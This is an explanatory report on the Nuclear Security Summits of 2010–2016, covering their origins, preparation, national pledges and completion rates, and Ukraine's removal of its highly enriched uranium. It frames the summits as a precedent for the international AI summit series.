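# The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010–2016 as a precedent for AI summits

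## Nuclear materials, the rules before 2010, and the two summit series

The Nuclear Security Summits were four meetings of national leaders between 2010 and 2016 on keeping the ingredients of a nuclear bomb away from terrorists. US President Barack Obama started the series, and about fifty states took part. The summits produced no treaty. Governments made voluntary pledges, singly or in groups, and reported on their progress at later meetings. In 2016 they deliberately ended the series and passed its work to existing international organisations. Since 2023 governments have held another series of summits, on artificial intelligence (AI), which has also relied on declarations and voluntary commitments.

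### Why the material is the bottleneck

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of the isotope U-235, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium counts as HEU at 20 percent or more, and at high enrichment it can be used in a bomb. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel during use, and a chemical plant must separate it from the spent fuel before it can be used in a weapon. HEU and separated plutonium are together called weapons-usable material.

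A terrorist group would find it harder to obtain this material than to build a crude nuclear device from it. Laura Holgate, a retired US ambassador who helped to prepare the summits, explains why in an essay for Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2018). Producing HEU or plutonium takes a large, expensive and technically demanding infrastructure, which experts generally think is beyond any non-state group. Building a crude device from finished material is easier because the device need not meet military requirements. An army wants small, reliable weapons that its soldiers can handle safely and that fit an aircraft or a missile. A terrorist group could use a large, simple device carried in a truck or a small boat, and would be little constrained by safety during assembly or the need for a test. Holgate concludes that the most effective defence is to deny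 access to the material.

Decades earlier, the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, had similarly found that a few people with modest equipment and no classified knowledge "could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive device", as Tobey recounts in *Descending From the Summit* (2016). Both judgements concern feasibility and don't estimate the probability of an attack.

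For a long time, there was more doubt about whether terrorists would want to set off a nuclear device than about whether they could. A 1986 US National Intelligence Estimate concluded that sophisticated terrorists could probably do so if they had a stolen weapon or enough material, but that it would defeat the political aims of the groups then known. Al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, weakened that reassurance in the 1990s, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 removed most of what remained. Tobey, a deputy administrator of the US National Nuclear Security Administration from 2006 to 2009, traces Washington's worst fears to a reported campfire conversation in August 2001, in which Osama bin Laden and a Pakistani nuclear scientist discussed how Al Qaeda might get nuclear weapons.

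Some material had also been lost or stolen. Loukianova reports in *Improving Nuclear Security* that an IAEA database listed sixteen confirmed incidents of illegal possession of HEU or plutonium between 1993 and 2013. Tobey quotes the Harvard scholar Matthew Bunn, who counted eighteen documented cases of theft or loss by 2010. The two figures cover different periods and probably rest on different criteria, but both show that leaks did occur and were few. Nobody had yet carried out an act of nuclear terrorism when Loukianova wrote in 2015, so the summits' effect on that danger is hard to measure.

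Radioactive sources, such as the cobalt and caesium in medical and industrial equipment, cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but someone could scatter them with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb". Such a bomb would probably kill few people, but it would spread panic and cost billions to clean up. Almost every country has these sources, many of them in hospitals and at open-air industrial sites that are hard to guard. In December 2013 armed attackers in Mexico stole a truck carrying a cobalt source that had come from a cancer clinic's old equipment. The summits also covered radioactive sources, but their main concern remained weapons-usable material.

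### Security, safety and safeguards

Nuclear security concerns deliberate acts by people who have no right to the material or who abuse their access to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access, illegal transfer and other malicious acts. Jalouneix (2017), drawing on the agency's glossaries, describes nuclear safety as the technical and organisational measures that prevent accidents or limit their effects. Safeguards are checks on governments, in which IAEA inspectors verify that a state is not diverting civil material to weapons. At a single reactor, a cooling failure is a safety problem, an employee stealing fuel is a security problem, and a government secretly sending the fuel to a weapons programme is a safeguards violation.

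International control over the three fields was uneven. Safeguards included inspections. In nuclear safety, agreement about the harm a reactor accident could do to people and the environment had led to regulatory mandates and industry standards meant to prevent another Chernobyl. Loukianova finds that agreement on the security threat formed much more slowly. One reason was secrecy, as states and companies were reluctant to exchange details about how they protected their sites because this could help an intruder. Some governments also felt that nuclear security was the responsibility of the few countries with nuclear arsenals, whose military programmes hold more than four fifths of the world's weapons-usable material.

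### The position in 2009

Civil nuclear programmes spread HEU around the world. Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civil nuclear technology, supplied research reactors running on HEU to universities across the United States and research centres abroad, and the Soviet Union supplied reactors to its client states. Scientists use research reactors for experiments and testing, not to generate electricity for the grid, and some facilities use HEU to make medical isotopes. In the early 1990s more than fifty states held over a kilogram of HEU or weapons-usable plutonium. Sixteen countries and Taiwan gave up all of theirs between 1992 and 2009, so the decline that continued during the summits had started well before them.

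By Bunn's account, dozens of countries still kept such material in 2010, at hundreds of sites, many of which urgently needed better security. In 2007 armed attackers raided a South African site that held hundreds of kilograms of HEU. In 2010 unarmed peace activists broke into a Belgian air base where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons.

Governments had long treated the protection of such places as a sovereign matter. Holgate adds that they assumed the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to be responsible stewards, and that the collapse of the Soviet Union upset this assumption by leaving nuclear weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as well as Russia. Worry about "loose nukes" soon reached national leaders, and the G7 countries and Russia held a summit on nuclear safety and security in Moscow on 19–20 April 1996, with France and Russia as co-chairs. Holgate places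 it in 1997, but the IAEA's *Text of the Moscow Nuclear Safety and Security Summit Declaration* (1996) confirms the earlier date.

That summit changed little in principle. It met a few days before the tenth anniversary of Chernobyl, and much of its declaration, which appears in full in the G7 Research Group's *Nuclear Safety and Security Summit Declaration* (1996), is about reactor safety and radioactive waste. On security, the leaders agreed to a programme against nuclear smuggling and urged all states to join the existing convention on physical protection. They still left security to individual states, reaffirming "the fundamental responsibility of nations" for the material in their possession.

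### Treaties, organisations and programmes

The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material was the only legally binding international undertaking in its field. It covered civil material during international transport but, as the IAEA explains, not nuclear facilities or material in use, storage or transport inside a country. The parties adopted an Amendment in 2005 to close that gap. It also added offences such as nuclear smuggling and the sabotage of facilities, and committed states to cooperate in recovering stolen material. But the Amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties, and it did not take effect until 8 May 2016, five weeks after the last summit.

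Even the Amended Convention leaves states considerable discretion. According to Roth's blog post *ICYMI*, states must make rules for physical protection and hold a review conference five years after entry into force. Kile's summary in *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security* says the protection must be "appropriate", and each state decides what that means for its own sites. Holgate could therefore still write in 2018 that no binding international rules or inspections existed to verify effective nuclear security. Her claim is too strong about law in general, since the Convention does bind its parties, but it is right about verification, since no foreign inspector can demand to check whether a site's physical protection works.

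In 2004, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which goes further in reach, though not in detail, by binding all UN members to maintain domestic controls against trafficking in nuclear material. The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, which opened for signature in 2005, promotes cooperation against the possession or use of radioactive material by terrorists.

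Most of the other arrangements were voluntary:

- The IAEA published guidance on nuclear security and offered training, equipment and technical advice to states that asked for them. It could also send foreign experts to assess a country's protection at that country's request, a peer review mission. Its database of trafficking incidents depends on what governments choose to report.
- INTERPOL, the international police organisation, coordinated police work on nuclear smuggling.
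- The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, which the G8 countries founded at their summit in Kananaskis, Canada, in 2002, coordinated money for security projects, at first mainly in the former Soviet Union.
- The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin announced in 2006, brought states together to share experience and build up their ability to prevent, detect and respond to nuclear terrorism.

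The practical work relied largely on American programmes. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar wrote the 1991 law that authorised the United States to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons and materials. The resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction programme paid for better storage, accounting, equipment and training, and helped rid Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine of nuclear weapons. After 2001 the effort spread to other regions. Bush doubled the budgets for nuclear security assistance, and in 2005 he and Putin agreed to finish the security upgrades at Russian sites by 2008. The Global Threat Reduction Initiative, a US programme started in 2004, removed civil HEU from third countries and helped reactors there close or change fuel.

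By the end of 2008, Tobey reports, 52 research reactors in 30 countries had switched from HEU to low-enriched fuel, and nearly two tonnes of fissile material had gone to secure storage in the United States or Russia. The two countries had also improved protection at 148 Russian storage sites for weapons and material. Russia had diluted nearly 400 tonnes of HEU into power-reactor fuel, which the United States bought and used to generate about a tenth of its electricity. Tobey helped to run these programmes, and his figures count equipment installed and material moved, which are easier to measure than how well local staff maintained the new protection afterwards.

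Before the summits, there were already treaties, several organisations and a record of successful projects. But the people running those projects could not decide for another country's government whether to close a facility, give up a familiar technology or pay for a lasting security force. These are political choices and can be expensive. Holgate gives this as the reason for bringing in national leaders.

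### The two series

The four nuclear summits followed at intervals of about two years.

| Date | City | Host | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 April 2010 | Washington, DC | United States | 47 |
| 26–27 March 2012 | Seoul | South Korea | 53 |
| 24–25 March 2014 | The Hague | Netherlands | 53 |
| 31 March–1 April 2016 | Washington, DC | United States | 52 |

Loukianova counts 46 countries at the first meeting, apparently not including the host. South Korea then invited six more, and membership stayed the same until Russia declined to attend in 2016.

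The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England. The first summit was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Later hosts widened the agenda.

| Date | Place | Host | Countries taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 28 and the EU |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea and United Kingdom | 10 and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) |
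| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India as co-chair | over 100 |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | India | about 118 |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva | Switzerland | not yet known |

The figures in the last column do not all measure the same thing. The Bletchley Park figure counts the countries listed in the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), including the United States and China. The figure for Seoul, where the leaders met by video link, counts the signatories listed in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Paris figure includes companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments, according to the summit text in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), so it overstates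 the number of states taking part. The New Delhi figure comes from The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026).

Sources also differ on the New Delhi dates. Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), a government page, gives 18–19 February, while Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed* (2026) gives 16–21 February. The Geneva dates come from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

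The nuclear summits kept to one narrow subject and a nearly fixed group of states, and they stopped after six years. Attendance at the AI summits has grown severalfold, and hosts are already lined up for meetings after the next one. What did the nuclear summits achieve, how did they achieve it, and would the same methods work for AI?

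## Obama's initiative and the preparation of the first summit, 2009–2010

Officials far below the head of government make most decisions about nuclear security, but an American election campaign brought the subject to national leaders. On 16 July 2008 Obama, then a senator running for president, spoke at Purdue University in Indiana about nuclear, biological and cyber threats. In the speech, published as *Remarks in West Lafayette, Indiana* (2008), he called nuclear terrorism the gravest danger and pointed to 50 tons of highly enriched uranium at civil sites in more than forty countries. He promised to lead a global effort to secure all loose nuclear material during his first term. CBS News reported that Sam Nunn, whose 1991 law had started American aid for securing Soviet weapons, appeared at the event and backed the pledge.

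Obama did not mention a summit in the speech, but his campaign promised one in a fact sheet released the same day, *Obama's New Plan to Confront 21st Century Threats* (2008). He would convene the leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and other key countries in 2009 "and regularly thereafter". The campaign also promised an extra $1 billion a year and a White House coordinator for nuclear security. Tobey traces the four-year deadline to a 2006 proposal by Bunn and Anthony Wier.

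As president, Obama repeated the promise in Prague on 5 April 2009. The speech (*Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic*, 2009) is best known for his commitment to seek a world without nuclear weapons. He spent much of it on arms reductions with Russia, a ban on nuclear tests and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Near the end, he turned to terrorism and announced an international effort to secure "all vulnerable nuclear material around the world within 4 years", starting with a summit that the United States would host within a year. He did not define "vulnerable", so people could disagree about when the goal had been met. Leaders at the summit adopted the goal in 2010, but the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, later found it increasingly clear that they would miss the deadline.

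Obama formally announced the summit at the G8 meeting in L'Aquila, Italy, in July 2009. When Laura Holgate joined the National Security Council staff the next month to design it, she received a thin file labelled "NSS". She recalls in *The Foreign Service Journal* that she worked with a few experts from the relevant agencies, and that they began by asking what results would justify convening "presidents, prime ministers, and kings". They had about eight months to prepare. Gary Samore, the White House coordinator for arms control and weapons of mass destruction, managed the summits during Obama's first term.

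The team decided to work outside the existing international bodies. Obama wanted a group small enough for a real discussion, and Holgate wanted to avoid the negotiating procedures of the United Nations. The guest list still grew to 47 states. A new treaty was not realistic. According to a Stanley Foundation brief on the first summit, senior US officials had already said that other governments did not want a new regime on nuclear security.

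### Why a meeting of leaders

There were good reasons not to involve leaders. Few of them knew anything about protecting nuclear sites, and a public failure at their level can close off later attempts at agreement. For this reason, Tobey explains, diplomats usually bring in leaders to conclude a finished deal or to break a deadlock after everything else has failed. The summit's size was another drawback, since ten-minute speeches by all 47 heads of delegation would alone have taken about eight hours.

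The organisers accepted these risks because they believed that governments already knew how to protect nuclear material but lacked the political will to pay for it. Samore told Tobey that the summits were useful chiefly as an "action forcing event", since each leader hoped to arrive with something to show. In 2009 many projects, including reactor conversions, removals of material and better physical protection, were still waiting for final approval, mainly because of bureaucratic delays. Each summit gave officials a deadline for finishing them.

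Some of what happened in 2010 fits this account. Diehl and Humphrey report in *The April 2010 Nuclear Security Summit* that Malaysia approved a new export control law only days before the meeting, and that Ukraine announced there that it would remove its HEU, after more than ten years of negotiation with Washington. But several leaders brought plans that were years old, so the summit probably helped to finish and publicise work that others had begun. The timing alone can't show how much of that work would have happened without the summit.

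The organisers also expected the preparations to educate governments from the top down. Anne Harrington, a deputy administrator of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, told Tobey that officials at every level became better informed as briefings for the leader moved up through a government, because ministers and their staff had to know about any subject the leader had to know about. Piet de Klerk, the Dutch diplomat who prepared the 2014 summit, similarly said in an interview with Davenport and Horner (2013), *Securing the 2014 Summit*, that leaders' participation led countries to check whether they had seriously considered all the IAEA's recommendations and whether their regulator had enough staff. When the interviewers asked how the summits had prevented nuclear terrorism, he conceded that it would be hard to trace specific changes to what the leaders had agreed. Samore, Harrington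 and de Klerk all worked on the summits or for governments that hosted them, so their testimony is informed but not impartial.

A senior US official who attended all four summits gave Tobey further reasons for involving leaders. They could produce results within months, while a treaty might take years or decades. Their presence would raise the standing of organisations such as the IAEA and INTERPOL, whose heads would sit at the same table. The Americans also wanted presidents and prime ministers to accept that they could not delegate responsibility for nuclear material, just as the chief executive of a company holding such material could not. Other governments resisted this idea. After negotiations over the 2016 communiqué, the leaders said only that they were "conscious of our responsibility".

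Finally, the organisers were counting on Obama himself. Holgate writes that his "star power" would attract leaders who did not see nuclear terrorism as a pressing concern, and would help to get commitments from them. Opinion polls support the first half of this claim. The Pew Research Center's *Confidence in Obama Lifts U.S. Image Around the World* (2009) reports a survey conducted from 18 May to 16 June 2009, a few weeks after the Prague speech. By Tobey's calculation from the Pew data, confidence that the US president would "do the right thing in world affairs" had risen by an average of more than 38 percentage points in 24 countries since 2008. In half of those countries, more than 70 percent of respondents now expressed this confidence.

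These figures measure public opinion, not the views of heads of government, and part of the rise reflects George W. Bush's unpopularity. But they show why a foreign leader might have gained at home from being photographed with Obama in 2010. Tobey thinks that leaders wanted to be seen with him and treated a discussion of nuclear security as "the cover charge". Of the 47 delegations, 38 included a head of state or government.

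### The sherpas' work

Each state invited to the summit appointed a sherpa, a senior official who could speak for the leader and make sure the rest of the government delivered what the leader promised. The term, also used by the G7 and G20, comes from the Himalayan guides who help climbers to a summit. A deputy, the sous-sherpa, handled more of the detail. In 2010 Samore was the American sherpa and Holgate was his sous-sherpa. By 2016 she was the sherpa.

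Once the guest list was final, Holgate's team explained the plan to the embassies in Washington and at meetings of the IAEA and the Global Partnership. Many diplomats feared that the summit would compete with the organisations already working on the problem. The Americans replied that it would strengthen them, which is one reason the 2010 documents refer so often to existing treaties and bodies.

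The sherpas then met three times before the first summit. According to Holgate, they spent much of this time on practical matters such as the order of speakers, the size of delegations and the seating. The sous-sherpas met separately and worked more on substance. They negotiated the communiqué, a joint statement that every leader would endorse, and they identified pledges that individual states could make. They also heard briefings on nuclear terrorism so that officials from very different countries would start with a shared understanding of the threat. Governments including those of Japan and the Netherlands held conferences to help with the preparations and begin drafting the communiqué.

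US diplomats sought the national pledges mostly outside these meetings. Embassies made repeated demarches (formal approaches to the host government), and senior officials in Washington contacted their counterparts directly. They asked for specific steps and offered technical assistance or simply political encouragement in return. The "house gifts" that leaders announced in 2010 were voluntary, but many resulted from these requests, and governments sometimes received American help to carry them out.

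The joint documents were more cautious because everyone had to accept them. In 2010 the leaders issued a short communiqué and a more specific Work Plan, both voluntary. Diehl and Humphrey point out that none of the conventions and initiatives in the Work Plan was new, and that the drafters avoided disputed subjects such as a treaty to end the production of material for weapons. Jon Kyl, a Republican senator, complained that the communiqué largely restated existing policy. This was fair to the text but left out the national pledges, where the organisers had put much of their effort.

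Preparations for later summits took longer. For The Hague in March 2014, the sherpas first met in Istanbul in November 2012, sixteen months ahead, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *2014* page. De Klerk told Davenport and Horner that he first tried to fit each new proposal into the communiqué and, if some countries could not accept it, left it to a smaller group of willing states. He said the leaders' promises so often applied only where "technically and economically feasible" because many delegations insisted on the phrase, and it was hard to argue that a measure should be required even if it was not feasible.

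Disarmament caused more trouble. Obama had announced the summit in a speech about abolishing nuclear weapons, and several states wanted the communiqués to say more about that goal. *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that this dispute delayed agreement on the 2012 communiqué until the last days before the Seoul meeting. In the Asan Institute's *Nuclear Security Summit*, South Korea's sherpa, Kim Bonghyun, recalled that non-aligned states had pressed to add non-proliferation to the agenda.

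The system depended on experienced officials staying in their posts. Choubey writes in *From Sprint to Marathon* that, before the 2014 summit, staff turnover often left countries silent in debates on important proposals they were expected to support. Their silence gave more weight to the few governments trying to slow the process down. Choubey worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that promoted several of these proposals, and bases the claim on conversations with officials who took part. Officials who stayed came to know one another well and later kept their network going through a Contact Group.

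### Exercises for leaders

Prepared speeches by some fifty leaders could fill a whole summit, so the hosts of the 2014 and 2016 meetings asked the leaders to respond to an imagined crisis. The Jerusalem Post reported that in The Hague, actors in a series of videos presented a plot to attack a large Western city with a dirty bomb. The leaders chose their responses from multiple-choice answers on interactive screens. *War games in The Hague* (McDonald-Gibson, 2014) quotes a British official who praised the exercise for getting leaders to share their own experience of such situations. It also reports that some leaders disliked seeing a serious subject turned into a game. German Chancellor Angela Merkel was reportedly one of them.

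The 2016 scenario used fake newscasts. In it, terrorists had bought radioactive isotopes through brokers on the dark web and were thought to be planning to spread them over a civilian area with a drone. Radiation monitors had caught one shipment, but others were believed to be on the move. Obama wanted the leaders to think about how their own governments would react, according to The Japan Times (2016), whose account comes from an unnamed British official because the session was closed.

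Lower-ranking officials also held exercises. About a month before the 2014 summit, the Dutch hosted a three-day exercise in Maastricht called @tomic 2014. In January 2016, the US Department of Energy and the Dutch foreign ministry held another, Apex Gold, for ministers and other senior delegates from 37 countries. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Apex Gold* fact sheet describes it as the first such exercise for ministers.

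Tobey judges the leaders' exercises highly successful despite early misgivings, but he doesn't connect them to any later change in a country's policy. Both scenarios concerned radioactive sources, although the summits' main purpose was to keep terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium and plutonium. A dirty bomb gave the leaders something to decide within minutes, while closing a reactor or shipping out its fuel is slower and would have been harder to dramatise.

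### Industry and outside experts

Private companies own many nuclear facilities and much of the material, so governments could not improve security without them. The industry held its own summits alongside the official ones, but De Klerk said the two had hardly interacted in Seoul. Soon after the Netherlands became the next host, it asked Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, to organise the industry summit. It set the timetable so that the sherpas would see the industry summit's preliminary conclusions while they were still drafting. Industry representatives also joined part of the sherpas' meeting in Ottawa in October 2013, though the sherpas remained free to ignore their advice.

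By 2016 the industry summit drew corporate representatives from about 35 countries. In a joint statement, the participants promised to protect their material to at least IAEA standards. They were less willing to discuss civil plutonium. Choubey reports that state-owned or state-dependent companies had blocked discussion of it at earlier industry summits. She argues that industry could not have solved the problem alone, because governments had invested heavily in plutonium programmes.

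Researchers and campaign groups also held parallel meetings, beginning with a conference in Washington the day before the first summit. In The Hague this became an official "knowledge summit". NTI also ran a series of private discussions in which sherpas and outside experts could speak without being quoted. The second discussion had 31 participants, according to NTI's *2nd Global Dialogue Rapporteurs Report* (2012). Joyce Connery, who helped to manage the 2010 summit, said that such groups could say things a government could not, supply research for officials to use and press Congress for money. Outside groups had already supplied the four-year goal. At the NTI meetings they also discussed with sherpas the principle that leaders cannot delegate responsibility, but other governments later weakened it.

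### Dependence on one president

Obama's central role helped the initiative at first but became a problem as his relations with other governments changed. According to CSIS, states with little earlier interest in nuclear security lined up in the first years for photographs with the president and brought pledges with them. After the Ukraine crisis of 2014, Russia ended its nuclear security cooperation with the United States and openly criticised the last summit, which it did not attend. Cuba and Iran, which had long-standing disputes with Washington, also attacked the initiative. Tobey concludes that Obama's personal appeal, "an asset at the outset, became a liability in the end", and suggests that his poor relationship with Putin may have contributed to Russia's absence.

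Some governments had seen the agenda as American from the beginning. Choubey disputes this and cites work that other countries led. China was helping Ghana convert a research reactor, and Canada was helping Jamaica. Her examples show that other states did real work, but not that they controlled the series. South Korea and the Netherlands hosted the second and third summits, but Obama announced in Berlin in 2013 that the United States would host a fourth, while the Dutch were still preparing the third. De Klerk said that his government knew in advance and that the news hardly affected its plans.

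Presidential attention did not guarantee funding either. Weeks before the final summit, Obama asked Congress to cut funding for international nuclear security cooperation by 24 percent from the previous year. His administration explained that many projects were complete and that work in Russia had ended. But Tobey notes that as late as 2013, the administration had expected to spend almost twice as much in 2017 as it requested.

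CSIS recommends sharing the leadership of such a series more widely, and cites the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia chaired together. Russia was still taking part in the initiative two years after the last summit. The United States had also offered to let Russia host the second summit, but it was not held there. The comparison is imperfect because the Global Initiative brings together officials and did not require Putin to travel to Washington as Obama's guest. Joint leadership might have limited the damage after 2014. But in 2010 it would also have made the summit less of an Obama event, and Obama's role was a large part of the attraction for leaders who had no other reason to come.

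## National commitments and how far they were carried out, 2010–2016

Every leader at the April 2010 Washington summit endorsed the same communiqué and Work Plan. Each government could also announce specific steps of its own choosing, called national commitments or "house gifts", and the other participants expected it to report on them at the next summit.

The joint texts were too vague to hold any state to. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012) assessed the first round of pledges country by country but left out the communiqué and the Work Plan, which set no measurable goals for individual states and qualified many requests with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "as soon as possible". According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, the 2012 Seoul communiqué urged states "in a position to do so" to speed up their approval of the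 2005 Amendment to the physical protection convention, so that it could take effect by 2014. The Amendment took effect in 2016. Because the communiqué did not name the states that had to act, no government had broken a promise when the 2014 date passed.

Each national commitment, or "house gift", came from a particular country and usually specified an action. Norway promised the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund $3.3 million over four years, Saudi Arabia promised to host a conference on Resolution 1540 for the Gulf states, and Vietnam promised to convert a research reactor from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium fuel. These promises were not legally binding, but a head of state or senior official had made them in front of other leaders. In *The Nuclear Security Summit*, Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016) argue that governments tried to fulfil their commitments before the next summit because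 they did not want to look weak on security there.

All 53 participating states made a national pledge at one or more of the summits. In 2010, however, 17 of the 47 participants had no pledge on the public record, including Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which all held highly enriched uranium. Some of the 17 may have made pledges in their summit speeches, most of which remained unpublished.

The progress reports began in 2012. At an early planning meeting for Seoul, governments rejected a common template, and some resisted reporting on non-binding promises at all. Even so, 49 of the 53 states submitted a report in 2012, and 49 did so again in 2014. Until then, most states had reported regularly on nuclear security only to the UN committee for Resolution 1540, or in a paragraph of their speech at the IAEA's annual conference. The new reports often ran to several pages. Cann and colleagues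 consider this a break with the assumption that good security requires secrecy.

### Completion rates

Two Washington organisations, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, calculated how many pledges governments had kept, which nobody at the summits did. In April 2011, a year after the first summit, they found that states had completed roughly 60 percent (Reif and Kim, *Nuclear Security Summit 1 Year Anniversary*, 2011). By February 2012, the figure was about 80 percent, with another 16 percent in progress, according to Cann and colleagues.

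The 2012 assessment is the most useful of the series because it gives a verdict on each pledge. Its country pages list 66 pledges by 30 states and mark 53 as completed and 12 as in progress. It found no visible progress on the remaining one, Kazakhstan's promise to "consider" hosting an international training centre. The researchers relied mainly on public documents, but also used replies to a questionnaire that a coalition of non-governmental groups had sent to the embassies and foreign ministries of all 47 participants in late 2010. They warn that governments may have taken steps they kept quiet about or were saving to announce in Seoul.

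Four years later, Cann and colleagues wrote that by the Seoul summit, states had fulfilled more than 90 percent of their 2010 pledges. Some of the difference reflects real progress. Ukraine, for example, announced the removal of its last HEU during the summit. But to raise the figure from 80 to 90 percent, states would have had to complete six or seven more pledges in about a month, and the 2016 report does not list them. The lower figure is safer to use because readers can check it pledge by pledge.

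| Assessment | National commitments counted | Share completed |
|---|---|---|
| Reif and Kim, April 2011 | over 50, by 29 states | about 60 percent |
| Cann and colleagues, March 2012 | over 60, by 30 states | about 80 percent |
| Cann and colleagues, March 2016 | 60 in 2010, about 100 more in 2012 | over 90 percent of the 2010 pledges |
| Kutchesfahani and colleagues, July 2018 | over 935, by 53 states | no overall figure |

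An 80 percent completion rate is high for voluntary promises, but many of these promises were easy to keep. China's pledge to "announce cooperation" on a training centre counted as completed once China signed a memorandum with the United States, before construction had begun. The United States had promised to request an IAEA peer review mission, and the request alone fulfilled the pledge. South Korea's pledge to host the 2012 summit was listed as completed in a report dated six days before the summit opened.

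Pledges of money were hard to verify. The IAEA's annual reports listed the donors to its Nuclear Security Fund but not the amounts, so the researchers treated Belgium's promised $300,000 as paid once Belgium was listed. They did the same for Norway, although its four-year pledge still had about two years to run.

Other completed pledges had physical results. Russia shut down its last plutonium-producing reactor within days of the first summit. In November 2010, Kazakhstan and the United States finished moving spent fuel from a closed Soviet-era reactor to a secure store in the east of the country. The fuel contained more than ten tonnes of HEU and three tonnes of plutonium, and moving it took twelve shipments over a year. The completion rate gives this operation the same weight as a workshop on recruiting guards that Canada hosted in Ontario.

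### Why the totals differ

The smaller totals are easy to reconcile. After the 2010 summit, the White House published a list of highlights with the pledges of 29 countries and the IAEA, but left out American pledges. Those 29 countries account for 54 of the 66 pledges in the 2012 assessment, which explains the "over 50" figure from 2011. The other 12 come from the American national statement. The Arms Control Association's overview gives 67, probably because it includes the IAEA's promise to publish revised guidance on physical protection.

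Kutchesfahani and colleagues describe the figure of more than 935 as the number of distinct commitments made over all four summits, with between 8 and 30 per state and an average of 18. But a chart in the same report shows just over 70 national commitments for 2010 and just over 100 for each later summit, or somewhere above 370 in total. At the 2016 summit, Obama said that the first three meetings had produced some 260 national commitments, close to the chart's total of about 270 for those meetings.

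The most likely reason is that the larger total includes actions that states reported, whether or not they had promised them beforehand. The researchers built their country profiles mainly from the progress reports of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Algeria made no pledge on the White House list in 2010, but its profile has 14 entries, not counting the joint statements it signed. They include a master's course in nuclear security, a satellite system for tracking sensitive shipments and several IAEA meetings that Algeria hosted. All of these may be useful, but measuring how often governments keep their promises requires a list of promises drawn up in advance, and the best such list is the one from 2010.

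The 2018 report is better as a guide to what governments preferred to do. More than 40 participating countries ran training, exercises or training centres, and more than 30 updated laws, regulations or official structures. Seventeen removed or disposed of nuclear material or reduced their use of HEU, and 15 improved physical protection or acquired security or detection equipment. Fewer countries had material to remove than staff to train, so the gap does not prove that states avoided the harder work, but it does mean that much of the large total consists of courses, meetings and legislation.

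### Ukraine gives up its HEU

Ukraine made one of the most demanding pledges of 2010. Its National Security and Defence Council approved the removal of the country's highly enriched uranium (HEU) on 6 April, six days before the leaders met (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Ukraine pledged to remove all HEU by 2012*, 2010). In Washington, President Viktor Yanukovych announced that all of it would be gone by the next summit, with half to leave by the end of 2010.

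In return, Obama offered technical and financial help. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Yanukovych* also confirmed that the assurances of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum remained in effect. In the memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on its territory.

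The removal took six operations. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2012) gives the amounts:

| Date | Place | HEU removed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Institute of Nuclear Research, Kyiv | 56 kg, spent fuel |
| December 2010 | Institute of Physics and Technology, Kharkiv | 16 kg, fresh |
| December 2010 | Sevastopol University | 25 kg, fresh |
| December 2010 | Institute of Nuclear Research, Kyiv | 10 kg, fresh |
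| By 27 March 2012 | the two sites that still held HEU | 128 kg |

Ukraine sent about 234 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Russia for dilution into low-enriched uranium, and Britain paid part of the cost. Ukraine met its main deadline on the last day of the Seoul summit.

It seems to have narrowly missed the interim one. By these figures, only about 46 percent of the HEU left in 2010, but Cann and colleagues wrote that two-thirds had gone and counted that part of the promise as fulfilled. They had to rely on outside estimates, which put the remaining stock at between 50 and 150 kilograms. At the low end of that range, the 2010 shipments would have been two-thirds of the total. The slip made no practical difference, but it shows how little independent assessors could know about a stockpile that a government had not fully declared in public.

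The United States took much longer to carry out its part of the agreement. A memorandum of September 2011 set out the terms, and the assistance was expected to cost more than $60 million. Ukraine received low-enriched replacement fuel fairly quickly. It was also due to receive a research installation in Kharkiv, the Neutron Source, for experiments and the production of medical isotopes. The installation is subcritical, meaning it cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own.

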